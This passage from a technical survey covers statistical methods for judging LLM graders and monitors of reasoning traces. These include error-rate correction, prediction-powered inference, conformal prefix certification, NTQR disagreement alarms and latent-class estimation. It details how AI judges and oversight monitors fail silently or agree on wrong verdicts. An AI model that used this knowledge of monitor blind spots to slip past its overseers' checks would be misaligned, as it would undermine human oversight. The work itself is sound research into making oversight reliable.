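The grader flags 34% of the traces, although only 20% are flawed. The formula recovers the true share: (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20.

Calibration cannot show which of the 340 flagged traces are flawed. Only 180 of them (53%) are, so a developer who discarded every flagged trace would lose almost as many sound traces as flawed ones. A pass is more reliable, since only 20 of the 660 passed traces (3%) are flawed. These percentages depend on how common flaws are. If half the traces were flawed, 82% of the same grader's flags would be correct.

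The statisticians Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the raw count errs in a predictable direction. With the error rates in the example, it overstates the flawed share when the true share is below two thirds and understates it above that. It also makes changes look smaller than they are. If a developer halves the flawed share from 20% to 10%, the flagged share falls only from 34% to 27%.

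The difference *c* − *a* determines how useful the grader is. When it is zero, the grader flags both kinds of trace equally often and the formula divides by zero. When it is small, the formula still works in principle but magnifies every error in the measured rates. With a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%, an error of one percentage point in *f* becomes an error of five points in *p*.

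### What a small labelled sample costs

In practice nobody knows *c* and *a* exactly. Experts label some traces, and the rates measured on those traces differ from the true ones by chance. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the result. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *p*²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*_flawed + (1 − *p*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*_sound] / (*c* − *a*)²,

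where *n* is the number of traces that only the grader has read, and *m*_flawed and *m*_sound are the numbers of flawed and sound traces in the labelled sample.

Suppose experts label 100 sound and 100 flawed traces, and the grader reads 1,000 more. The estimate in the example is then 20%, with a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. If the grader reads a million traces instead, the margin only falls to about 9 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels. Nearly all of that uncertainty is about the false alarm rate, since most of the traces are sound. Experts would therefore do better to label more sound traces and fewer flawed ones. Labelling 168 sound and 32 flawed traces reduces the margin to about 7.5 points. Lee and colleagues turn this into a procedure in which experts first label about ten traces of each kind, then use the results to choose the rest.

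They tested the method in simulations with a judge that caught 70% of wrong responses and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones. Their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals computed from the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled out.

But if experts are available, they could label a random sample of traces and estimate the share that are flawed without a grader. With 200 labels in the example, this gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points, smaller than the corrected grader's. The correction uses the labels only to measure the grader, not to estimate the share of flawed traces directly.

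Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected grader beats human labels alone. If it is equally accurate on sound and flawed traces, it must judge at least 85% of each correctly to have any chance, and 89% when a fifth of the traces are flawed. They then compared seven recent graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot responses. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether a grader is accurate enough also depends on the task.

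### Prediction-powered inference

Both sources of information can go into one estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a small labelled dataset with many machine predictions, and tested it on data from fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology. It makes no assumptions about the system that supplies the predictions. Applied to a grader, the estimate is

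share flagged in the large batch + (share flawed − share flagged in the labelled sample).

The term in brackets measures the grader's net error. Suppose experts label 200 random traces and find 40 flawed (20%), while the grader flags 68 of the same traces (34%). The net error is then −14 percentage points. If the grader also flags 34% of the large batch, the estimate is 34% − 14% = 20%.

A poor grader can make this estimate less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that mixes the prediction-powered estimate with the plain average of the labels. The data determine the weight, so a useless grader receives a weight near zero. In the example the best weight is about one half. With 200 random labels and as many grader verdicts as we like, the methods compare as follows:

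| Method | 95% margin around a flawed share of 20% |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±7.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference without the weight | ±5.6 points |
| Expert labels with no grader | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±4.5 points |

The correction formula has an advantage not shown in this table: it can remain accurate when the share of flawed traces differs between the labelled set and the new batch. Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled traces to be a random sample of the kind of batch under study. Suppose that half the traces in the labelled set were flawed, but only a fifth of those in the new batch were. The grader flags 55% of the labelled traces when only 50% are flawed, so its net error is −5 points. It flags 34% of the new batch, so the prediction-powered estimate is 34% − 5% = 29%. The correction formula still gives 20%,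 because it takes only *c* and *a* from the labelled set. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the share of correct responses differed between the labelled and new data.

Both methods give wrong estimates if *c* and *a* differ on the new traces. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds a judge's error rates into the estimate, and has an extension that lets those rates vary by type of output. This helps when developers know which types matter, but it leaves fewer labels for each type.

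### How much labelling a grader can save

The best method in the table makes 200 labels about as informative as 307, a gain of 54%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how large this gain can ever be. They define the *sample efficiency factor* as the number by which a grader effectively multiplies the expert labels. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, the factor is at most

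1 / (1 − ρ²),

however many verdicts the grader supplies. They prove that prediction-powered inference with the best weight achieves the lowest variance of any unbiased method that has only correct-or-incorrect verdicts to work with and treats the grader as a black box.

Their main theorem compares the grader with the model it judges. Let *b* be the share of the model's outputs that are correct, and let the *agreement rate* be the share of outputs on which the grader's verdict matches the truth. If the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than *b*, then ρ² is at most one half. The factor is then at most 2, so the grader can at best halve the number of labels experts must provide.

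The theorem is less surprising when compared with the case of a grader that passes every output. That grader is correct whenever the model is, so its agreement rate is exactly *b*, but its verdicts contain no information. A grader that meets the theorem's condition is no more accurate. It can still be informative, because it may make different mistakes, but only to a limited extent.

Dorner and colleagues measured the factor for models of 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot responses. It was often well below 2, and exceeded 2 only when the strongest models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The factor rose when the judge gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts, but it stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5, a stronger model. Today's models are much better, but the theorem concerns the grader's accuracy relative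 to the model it judges, so it applies just as well when both improve together.

The theorem does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, as the first view holds it is. If the grader makes at most half as many mistakes as the model, the upper limit rises from 2 to 4. In the running example, reducing the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise the factor from 1.5 to about 3. Calibration therefore saves a lot of expert work only when judging is easier than doing the task, and the labelled sample can show whether it is.

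Like plain accuracy, a high agreement rate can hide a grader whose verdicts carry no information. A grader with high agreement can even rank models in reverse order. Suppose several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the grader gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. Each additional correct answer contradicts the grader and counts as a mistake, so the best model receives the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues produced this kind of effect by scoring Claude Sonnet and artificially improved versions of it against the answers of GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on MMLU. They calculate that, without further information about a grader's errors, ranking models whose scores differ by only a few percentage points would require an agreement rate above 99%.

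### Certifying the beginning of a trace

The methods so far estimate how many traces are flawed, but a user with a single trace wants to know how much of it is safe to keep. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes CROP, a procedure that keeps the beginning of a trace and limits how often the kept part contains an error.

CROP needs a grader that gives each step a risk score, and a set of *n* traces with labelled steps that played no part in training the grader. The user chooses a tolerated risk α, such as 5%. The procedure has three stages:

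1. For a given threshold, CROP keeps the steps of each labelled trace from the start until the first step whose risk score exceeds the threshold.
2. It counts the labelled traces whose kept part contains an error. If this number is *k*, the threshold is acceptable when (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.
3. It chooses the highest acceptable threshold and applies it to new traces. If no threshold is acceptable, it keeps nothing.

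One of the paper's examples is a word problem about a boy with 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, who loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The first two steps of the trace correctly give 90 cards at the start and 32 water cards after the loss. The third step adds 14 to 90 and gets 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards. Its risk score is 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP keeps only the first two steps. A model that continues from there gets 96 cards and the right answer, 33%.

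The rule guarantees that the kept part of a new trace contains a labelled error with probability at most α. With 199 labelled traces and α at 5%, the rule allows at most 9 failures. Including the new trace, at most 10 of the 200 fail at that threshold. If the new trace is equally likely to be any of the 200, its chance of failing is at most 10 in 200, or 5%. An α of 5% requires at least 19 labelled traces, because with fewer the fraction exceeds 5% even when none of them fail.

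The argument assumes that the labelled and new traces are *exchangeable*, meaning that they could swap places without changing the probabilities. This holds if the traces come independently from the same kind of task, the same model and prompt, and the same labelling method. The steps within a trace can depend on one another in any way.

CROP does not require an accurate grader. A bad one only lowers the threshold, so CROP keeps less of each trace. At a tolerated risk of 5% on GSM8K, CROP kept 82% of steps on average, compared with 78% for a method that accepts or rejects whole traces, though the uncertainty in these figures is about as large as the difference. Cheung and colleagues also found that CROP sometimes kept less when the grader had a better AUROC. A grader can separate good steps from bad ones well overall but still give a few early errors very low risk scores, which forces the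 threshold down.

The guarantee applies only to the average over all traces, including those of which CROP keeps nothing. If CROP kept nothing of half the traces, up to 10% of the remaining prefixes could contain an error without breaking a 5% limit. If only 4% of traces contained an error, CROP could keep every trace whole and still meet the limit. The guarantee also covers only labelled errors. With labels from Math-Shepherd, it limits how often CROP keeps a step labelled bad because of its continuations, whether or not that step is wrong.

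### Three published audits

Many researchers who use a language model as a judge have people check only a small sample of its verdicts. The researchers report the rate of agreement and then use the judge on everything else.

In *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code*, Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025) had models write chains of deductions that expose a student's misconception about programming. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each chain was valid, and justified using a judge with the first view's premise that verification is much easier than generation. A programmer with knowledge of theorem proving also judged 30 of the chains and agreed with Claude on 23 of them (76.7%).

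In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make them use a particular reasoning strategy, such as backtracking. Judges then decided whether the resulting trace showed the strategy more clearly than the original. On 200 pairs, the judges agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. This audit did not test whether the judges could tell if the reasoning was sound.

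In *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program checked the final answers of reasoning traces, and Llama 3 70B judged the cases the program could not settle. The researchers checked 100 of the judge's labels by hand and report agreement of "over 95%" without an exact count, so at least 96 must have matched.

Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives these ranges:

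| Audit | Agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Hossami and Bunescu | 23 of 30 | 59% to 88% |
| Fang and colleagues | about 164 of 200 | 76% to 87% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 96 of 100, the lowest count that fits | 90% to 98% |

The 30-item audit is compatible with a judge that disagrees with the expert on anywhere from one chain in eight to two in five. Splitting an audit into categories widens the range further. Fang and colleagues had 40 pairs for each strategy, so their 75% agreement on planning has an interval from 60% to 86%.

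More seriously, none of the three gives separate figures for false passes and false alarms, so nobody can apply the correction formula to the results. The judge in Al-Hossami and Bunescu's study passed 91.1% of the chains that GPT-5 wrote at its medium reasoning setting. If the disagreement rate of 23.3% applied to these chains and every disagreement were a false pass, only 68% would be valid. If some were false alarms, the valid share would be higher.

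The agreement rate also needs a baseline. Claude passed between 85% and 91% of the chains from the three model settings in the audit. If the expert passed a similar share, a judge that approved every chain would have agreed with the expert more often than Claude did. Al-Hossami and Bunescu don't report the expert's pass rate, so this comparison is not possible.

In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang and colleagues also used the judge's verdicts as ground truth to build and test another grader, TRACED, which predicts from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning is correct. Errors in the verdicts therefore affect both what TRACED learns and how accurate it appears. The effect is probably small, since the program settled most of the cases, but the example shows how people can overlook a judge's measured error rate when they use its verdicts as data.

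A proper measurement takes much more work than any of these audits. Experts need about 138 flawed traces to measure a catch rate of about 90% to within 5 points. If a fifth of the traces are flawed, they must label about 690 random traces to find that many. This would take about 1,700 hours at the two and a half hours per solution that Pandit and colleagues needed for hard mathematics.

### A statistical model of the grader

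The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, proposes assessing a grader and answering a research question in the same analysis. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes how to do this with Bayesian generalised linear models, which express an outcome as a weighted sum of factors and give a range of plausible values for each weight.

A minimal version for pass-or-fail verdicts is

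log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if a language model graded the trace, 0 if a person did).

In the running example, experts would pass 80% of the traces and the grader 66%, so β₁ would be about −0.7. A value near zero would mean the grader passes about as many traces as the experts do. Further terms can represent the model that wrote the trace, the trace's length, or whether that model and the grader belong to the same family. These matter because autograders, as UK AISI calls such judges, tend to favour long outputs and those of related models. The approach also works for scores on a scale and counts of mistakes.

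Researchers can see which circumstances change the grader's behaviour and how uncertain each effect is, which a single agreement rate doesn't show. With few labels, the uncertainty ranges are wide and the estimates shouldn't be relied on. But a weight such as β₁ measures only the net difference in strictness. In the example, it combines 160 false alarms with 20 false passes. A grader with equal numbers of both would have a weight of zero, however many mistakes it made. Separating the two kinds of error still requires comparing human and machine verdicts on the same traces.

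### When the labels themselves are disputed

All of these methods treat the labels as correct, but human annotators make mistakes and disagree. The three annotators in Fang and colleagues' audit reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Annotators agree more on simpler material, such as Tyen and colleagues' logical deduction puzzles.

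Even rare labelling mistakes can distort the measured error rates. If experts mislabel 5% of the flawed traces and 5% of the sound ones in the 1,000-trace example, independently of the grader, they correctly label 190 traces as flawed but also give that label to 40 sound ones. The grader flags 171 of the 190 and 8 of the 40, so its catch rate appears to be 179 out of 230, or 78%, when it is really 90%. Putting the distorted rates into the correction formula gives a flawed share of 23%, which is the share the experts labelled as flawed, including their mistakes.

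Shared mistakes distort the result in the other direction. If the experts overlook exactly the 20 flawed traces that the grader passes, its catch rate appears to be 100%. This case is more dangerous because the errors hardest for a grader to detect may also be hard for a tired expert, and nothing in the data reveals the problem.

If three people each mislabel 5% of traces independently, their majority vote is wrong on only 0.7%. But voting does not correct mistakes they share, just as repeated grading does not correct mistakes the grader makes every time.

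Some disagreements are about standards. Al-Hossami and Bunescu consider their figure of 76.7% very conservative, because their expert objected when the judge accepted loose terminology, such as "conditional expression" for an ordinary condition. They argue that such slips hardly affect whether the reasoning is sound. But the judge's instructions required every claim about Python's constructs to be correct, so the expert may simply have applied the stated rule more strictly. Under a looser rule, the same judge would have a lower false pass rate even though its verdicts stayed the same. A catch rate therefore has a definite meaning only once people agree on what counts as a flaw. Lee and colleagues assume that a fixed procedure has already settled such disputes, and leave methods that model human disagreement to future work.

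## Third view: disagreement between graders exposes their errors without an answer key

Calibration needs expert labels, which are slow to produce and sometimes disputed. The third view starts from whether graders agree, which developers can observe without labels. If one grader passes a trace and another flags it, one of them is wrong, even if we don't know which. The pattern of agreement and disagreement over a whole batch lets developers infer limits on how accurate the graders could be.

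The main advocate of this view is Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel, who works on NTQR. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), he responds to the regress by replacing the next model in the chain with a count. Counting doesn't require understanding the traces, so it works even if the graders are more intelligent than the people supervising them. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare it to a smoke alarm, which can warn of a fire without identifying its cause.

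The method requires graders to choose from a fixed list of verdicts, as in a multiple-choice exam. NTQR's documentation claims that only such exams can end the chain of graders checking other graders, because only they have formal rules to check the graders against. Judging whether a trace is flawed or sound is such an exam, with two options per question.

### What one grader's verdicts reveal

Suppose a batch has *N* traces, of which *W* are flawed and *S* are sound. A grader flags *F* of them. If it catches *C* of the flawed traces and passes *P* of the sound ones, the other *S* − *P* sound traces are false alarms, so

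*F* = *C* + *S* − *P*.

Since *S* = *N* − *W*, this gives

*P* = *N* − *W* − *F* + *C*.

We know *N* and *F* but not the other three numbers. For any assumed *W*, the equation implies that each additional flawed trace among the flagged traces means one fewer false alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues call the equation an axiom because every grader satisfies it on every batch.

A batch of 281 traces allows 3,777,484 combinations of *W*, *C* and *P*, but only 7,140 remain once we know that a grader flagged 27 traces. These still include a perfect score, in which exactly those 27 traces are flawed, and a score of zero, in which exactly those 27 are sound. One grader's verdicts therefore can't show that it is unreliable, but adding a second grader's verdicts on the same traces can, because *W* must be the same for both.

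### An alarm worked by hand

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tested the idea on 281 of PaLM 2's arithmetic traces from BIG-Bench Mistake. They left out the 19 traces in which the reasoning was sound but the answer was wrong, or the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right, which are some of the cases where grading the reasoning matters most. Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo, all much weaker than current models, judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers required a grader to be right on more than half of the flawed traces and more than half of the sound ones.

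Mistral Large flagged 27 traces, so it can have caught more than half of the flawed ones only if there are at most 53. GPT-4-Turbo passed 47 traces, so it can have passed more than half of the sound ones only if there are at most 93, which leaves at least 188 flawed. These two conditions cannot both hold, so at least one of the graders fails the requirement, whatever the correct labels are.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. A grader that is right on more than a share *x* of each kind flags more than *xW* traces and fewer than *W* + (1 − *x*)*S*. These limits are (1 − *x*)*N* apart, whatever *W* is, so two graders whose flag counts differ by at least that much can't both meet the requirement. For 281 traces, the limits are 140.5 apart at a required accuracy of 50% and 28.1 apart at 90%. The last row of the table uses a run in NTQR's documentation with Gemini Pro in place of Claude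 Haiku.

| Graders | Traces flagged | Difference | Alarm at 50%? | Alarm at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo | 27 and 234 | 207 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large and Claude Haiku | 27 and 146 | 119 | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku and GPT-4-Turbo | 146 and 234 | 88 | No | Yes |
| Gemini Pro and Mistral Large | 27 and 27 | 0 | No | No |

For Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo, the rule gives a tighter limit than 50%. Their difference of 207 means that at least one of them was right on at most 26% of one kind of trace. Mistral Large in fact caught only 26 of the 237 flawed traces, or 11%.

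Anyone can check this result by repeating the arithmetic, so no further model has to confirm it. Larger problems need software, which can have bugs. NTQR's documentation includes the question "who or what verified NTQR?" and lists properties that a correct program must have. But checking a program that counts verdicts is much easier than checking a language model's judgment of a proof.

The alarm doesn't show which grader is failing. GPT-4-Turbo must be at fault if at most 53 traces are flawed, Mistral Large if at least 188 are, and both if the number is in between. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues note that even imprecise outside information about the number of flawed traces can narrow this down. Suppose an expert reads ten random traces and finds eight flawed. If the batch had at most 53 flawed traces, the chance of finding so many would be below 1 in 10,000, so Mistral Large is almost certainly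 at fault. This check takes far fewer labels than the roughly 690 needed to measure a catch rate to within five points, although it answers a simpler question.

### When graders agree on the wrong verdict

A silent alarm is not evidence that the graders are reliable. Gemini Pro caught only 21 of the 237 flawed traces and Mistral Large only 26, but they flagged the same number of traces in total, so the alarm stays silent no matter what accuracy is required.

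Corrada-Emmanuel describes a stronger alarm that also compares the verdicts trace by trace. It can detect a problem when two graders have the same totals but disagree on every trace. With two possible verdicts, exactly one grader is wrong in each disagreement, so if two graders disagree on a share *d* of the traces, they can't both be right on more than 1 − *d*/2 of each kind of trace.

Gemini Pro and Mistral Large disagreed on 50 traces, or 18% of the batch, and flagged only two traces in common. This proves only that at least one grader is 91% accurate or less on flawed traces, sound traces or both. In fact, 237 traces were flawed, and both graders passed most of them. But their verdicts would also fit a batch in which only the two traces they both flagged were flawed. In that case, both graders would have caught every flawed trace and passed 91% of the sound ones.

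Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using enough graders that a few are more likely to fail than all of them at once. NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer* presents the alarms as one part of a broader monitoring system. The alarms also apply only to the current batch, with no guarantee about future traces, and can't locate or correct an error in a trace.

### Grades with three options

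Many graders choose the better of two responses or declare a tie, so they have three options. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the alarm to verdicts with any number of options. A program goes through every possible split of the correct verdicts among the options and checks whether all the graders could meet the required accuracy. The alarm goes off if no split would allow this.

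The example has 25 pairs of chatbot responses from MT-Bench. For each pair, a grader prefers the first response, prefers the second or declares a tie, so there are 351 ways to divide the correct answers among the three options. The first grader is the combined vote of MT-Bench's authors, who preferred the first response 5 times and the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties. The other grader, GPT-4, preferred the first response 4 times and the second 18 times, and declared 3 ties. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these counts trigger an alarm at any required accuracy above 46%.

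The printed counts do not support that figure. Suppose the correct answers are 6 wins for the first response, 15 for the second and 4 ties. The two graders could then have the following scores:

| Correct verdict | MT-Bench's authors | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Second response | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Tie | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Both graders are right on at least two thirds of every kind of pair, so an alarm set at 50% cannot go off. It goes off only if the requirement is "more than two thirds" or stricter. For both graders to exceed two thirds on every kind, there could be at most 5 wins for the first response, 14 for the second and 4 ties, which add up to only 23 of the 25 pairs.

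The difference matters because both graders did fall below 50%, and an alarm set at 50% would have missed both failures. Measured against the votes of human experts, the MT-Bench team identified only one of the four wins for the first response, and GPT-4 identified at most one of the seven ties.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that two-valued scores from weak judges can determine the true ranking of models under mild assumptions. With three or more possible scores, recovering the ranking from the judges' scores alone requires further assumptions.

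An alarm can also go off because the graders follow different standards, in which case there may be no single set of correct answers. In MT-Bench, human experts agree about 80% of the time. If two experts disagree on 20% of the items and each item has one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong on at least 10% of the items. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that researchers who build answer keys from disagreeing experts report how accurate those experts could be, given their disagreements. This would also help with the disputed labels that calibration relies on.

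### Estimating the error rates

The alarm rules out some error rates but doesn't estimate the actual ones. To estimate them, Corrada-Emmanuel assumes that the graders make *independent errors*. This means that when a trace is flawed, one grader missing the flaw doesn't change the chance that another misses it, and when a trace is sound, one grader wrongly flagging it doesn't change the chance that another does.

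*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) illustrates the idea with Plato's story of sailors who quarrel over who should captain their ship. The owner could give them an exam on sailing instead of asking them to vote for a captain. If at least three sailors make independent errors, the owner can work out how well each did from their answers alone, without knowing the correct ones.

As before, *p* is the share of traces that are flawed, *c* is a grader's catch rate and *a* is its false alarm rate. One grader flags a share *f*₁ = *pc*₁ + (1 − *p*)*a*₁ of the traces, and another flags a share *f*₂ = *pc*₂ + (1 − *p*)*a*₂.

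If the errors are independent, the share that both flag is

*f*₁₂ = *pc*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *p*)*a*₁*a*₂.

If the two graders' flags were entirely unrelated, they would overlap on a share *f*₁*f*₂ of the traces. Subtracting this from the actual overlap gives

*f*₁₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*c*₁ − *a*₁)(*c*₂ − *a*₂).

The left side contains only observed counts. The right side shows that the overlap is informative because two graders that both flag flawed traces more often than sound ones will flag the same traces more often than they would by chance.

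Three graders have three such overlaps. Adding their three individual flag counts and the number of traces that all three flag gives seven independent observations. These match the seven unknowns, which are the share of traces that are flawed, three catch rates and three false alarm rates. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains this count for medical tests.

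NTQR's documentation applies this method to Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo on the 281 traces. Gemini Pro and Mistral Large both flagged 2 traces, Gemini Pro and GPT-4-Turbo 21, and Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo 26. All three flagged 2. The equations have two solutions:

| | Truth | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traces that are flawed | 84.3% | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini Pro: flawed traces caught | 8.9% | 8.0% | 15.2% |
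| Gemini Pro: sound traces passed | 86.4% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Mistral Large: flawed traces caught | 11.0% | 13.4% | −3.6% |
| Mistral Large: sound traces passed | 97.7% | 103.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: flawed traces caught | 89.0% | 92.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: sound traces passed | 47.7% | 49.6% | 7.2% |

Relabeling every flawed trace as sound, and vice versa, turns one solution into the other. This changes *p* to 1 − *p* and swaps each grader's catch rate with its false alarm rate. The graders' verdicts stay the same, so the counts can't show which solution is correct.

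Choosing between the solutions requires outside knowledge. Here it would be enough to know that most traces are flawed, or that GPT-4-Turbo does better than guessing. Assuming that every grader does better than guessing would not work, because neither solution satisfies that assumption. Gemini Pro did in fact flag sound traces more often than flawed ones. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues accept that a person in charge must always choose the correct solution, so the method still requires some human judgment.

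### What an accuracy of 103.6% signals

Solution 1 is fairly close to the truth, but it puts Mistral Large's pass rate on sound traces at 103.6%. A rate above 100% is impossible, so the assumption of independent errors must be false for this batch. GPT-4-Turbo flagged all 26 of the flawed traces that Mistral Large caught, where independence would predict about 23, and that small excess was enough to push the estimate above 100%.

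NTQR's documentation treats such a result as a useful warning. It also offers a repair that looks for the nearest possible whole-number counts. This gives 217 flawed traces instead of the true 237, with Gemini Pro catching 17 of them, Mistral Large 27 and GPT-4-Turbo 202. The repaired counts still correctly show that Gemini Pro and Mistral Large miss nearly all the flaws.

The warning is stronger when Claude Haiku replaces Gemini Pro, because the counts published by Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues then require the square root of a negative number, so there is no real solution. Claude Haiku and Mistral Large each overlapped with GPT-4-Turbo more than expected by chance. If the graders' errors were independent, those two would also have to overlap with each other more than expected by chance. They flagged only 12 traces in common, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

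A subtler sign is an irrational estimate. The true flawed share must be a whole number divided by 281, but the solutions contain a square root that doesn't simplify to a fraction, so the errors cannot be exactly independent. This sign doesn't show how far the estimate is from the truth, and developers should expect to see it most of the time because real graders will rarely be exactly independent on a finite batch.

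A wrong estimate can also look reasonable. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) reports a test where the method estimated the share of one label at 21.1% when it was really 40%. In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) shows mathematically that the method has blind spots when graders are even slightly correlated. *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (2020) proved that graders' verdicts alone can't provide a general solution, only special ones when errors are close to independent.

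The method can fail without warning. Suppose 400 of 1,000 traces are flawed, and 100 of these contain a kind of flaw that none of three graders can detect. Each grader flags 90% of the other 300 flawed traces. Each also flags a random 10% of the sound traces and of the 100 with undetectable flaws, and the graders' errors are otherwise independent. Their verdicts then follow exactly the pattern expected from independent graders in a batch with 300 flawed traces. The method would estimate a flawed share of 30% and catch rates of 90%, which are plausible figures, when the true ones are 40% and 70%.

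### Majority vote on the same traces

A simpler way to use several graders is to take a majority vote. Of the 281 traces, 237 (84.3%) are flawed, but a majority of Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo flagged only 45 (16%). The majority caught 42 of the flawed traces and was right on 30% of all traces, while GPT-4-Turbo alone was right on 83%. Gemini Pro and Mistral Large outvoted GPT-4-Turbo on 169 flawed traces that it had flagged.

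NTQR's documentation gives a majority-vote estimate of 84.0%, which seems almost perfect but assumes that the majority is always wrong, so that the 236 traces it passed are the flawed ones. An ordinary majority vote would not give this number. Even under that assumption, the close match is partly luck, because 41 of those 236 traces were sound, as were 3 of the 45 flagged ones.

Treating the majority's verdicts as an answer key also gives the graders misleading scores. Mistral Large actually catches 11% of flawed traces, but scored this way it appears to catch 58% and pass almost all the sound ones, so it seems to meet the 50% requirement.

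Majority vote works well when every grader is right more often than not on both kinds of trace. In one test in NTQR's documentation, the researchers reversed some verdicts so that all three graders met this condition. The majority then flagged 236 traces, almost exactly the true number, while the nearest valid estimate from the independence method was 244. The independence method is therefore not always more accurate. Its advantages are that it can handle graders that do worse than guessing and that it sometimes gives a warning when its assumption fails.

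Majority votes among much newer models can still be unreliable. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, read traces about security flaws in code. Even with the reference answers, their majority verdicts agreed only weakly with human labels. Cohen's kappa was between 0.16 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

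### Older work on medical tests

Medical statisticians worked on the same problem decades earlier, because doctors often need to evaluate a test when no perfect test exists. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of individual observers from medical records without knowing the patients' true conditions. Applied to graders, their method works as follows:

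1. Start with a guess at how likely each trace is to be flawed, such as the share of graders that flag it.
2. Estimate each grader's catch rate and false alarm rate as if these guesses were correct.
3. Use the estimated rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to graders that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

This method also assumes independent errors. All its estimates lie between 0% and 100%, so a user never sees a warning like 103.6%.

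*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates with only two tests, by giving both to two groups of people with different rates of disease. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups. The two groups provide six independent counts for six unknowns: the disease rate in each group and two error rates for each test. For graders, the groups could be traces from easy and hard problems, provided the graders' error rates don't change with difficulty.

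Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district and a sanatorium, where the estimated disease rates were about 3% and 72%. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis had found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. The method can work well when the tests are accurate and the two groups have very different disease rates.

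Hui and Walter had already described several features of Corrada-Emmanuel's method. They stated the two mirror solutions correctly, including the exchange of catch rates and false alarm rates, which Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues omit from their printed formula. They also noted that choosing between the solutions requires prior knowledge, and that the equations can give complex or out-of-range numbers. In such cases they recommended finding the best estimate within the possible range, whereas Corrada-Emmanuel treats the impossible number as a warning.

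Later researchers found that dependence between tests is hard to detect. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that a wrong assumption about how tests depend on one another can bias the estimated error rates and disease rate. With only a few tests, models with different assumptions can fit the data about equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that the assumption is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are usually very difficult to distinguish with ten tests or fewer.

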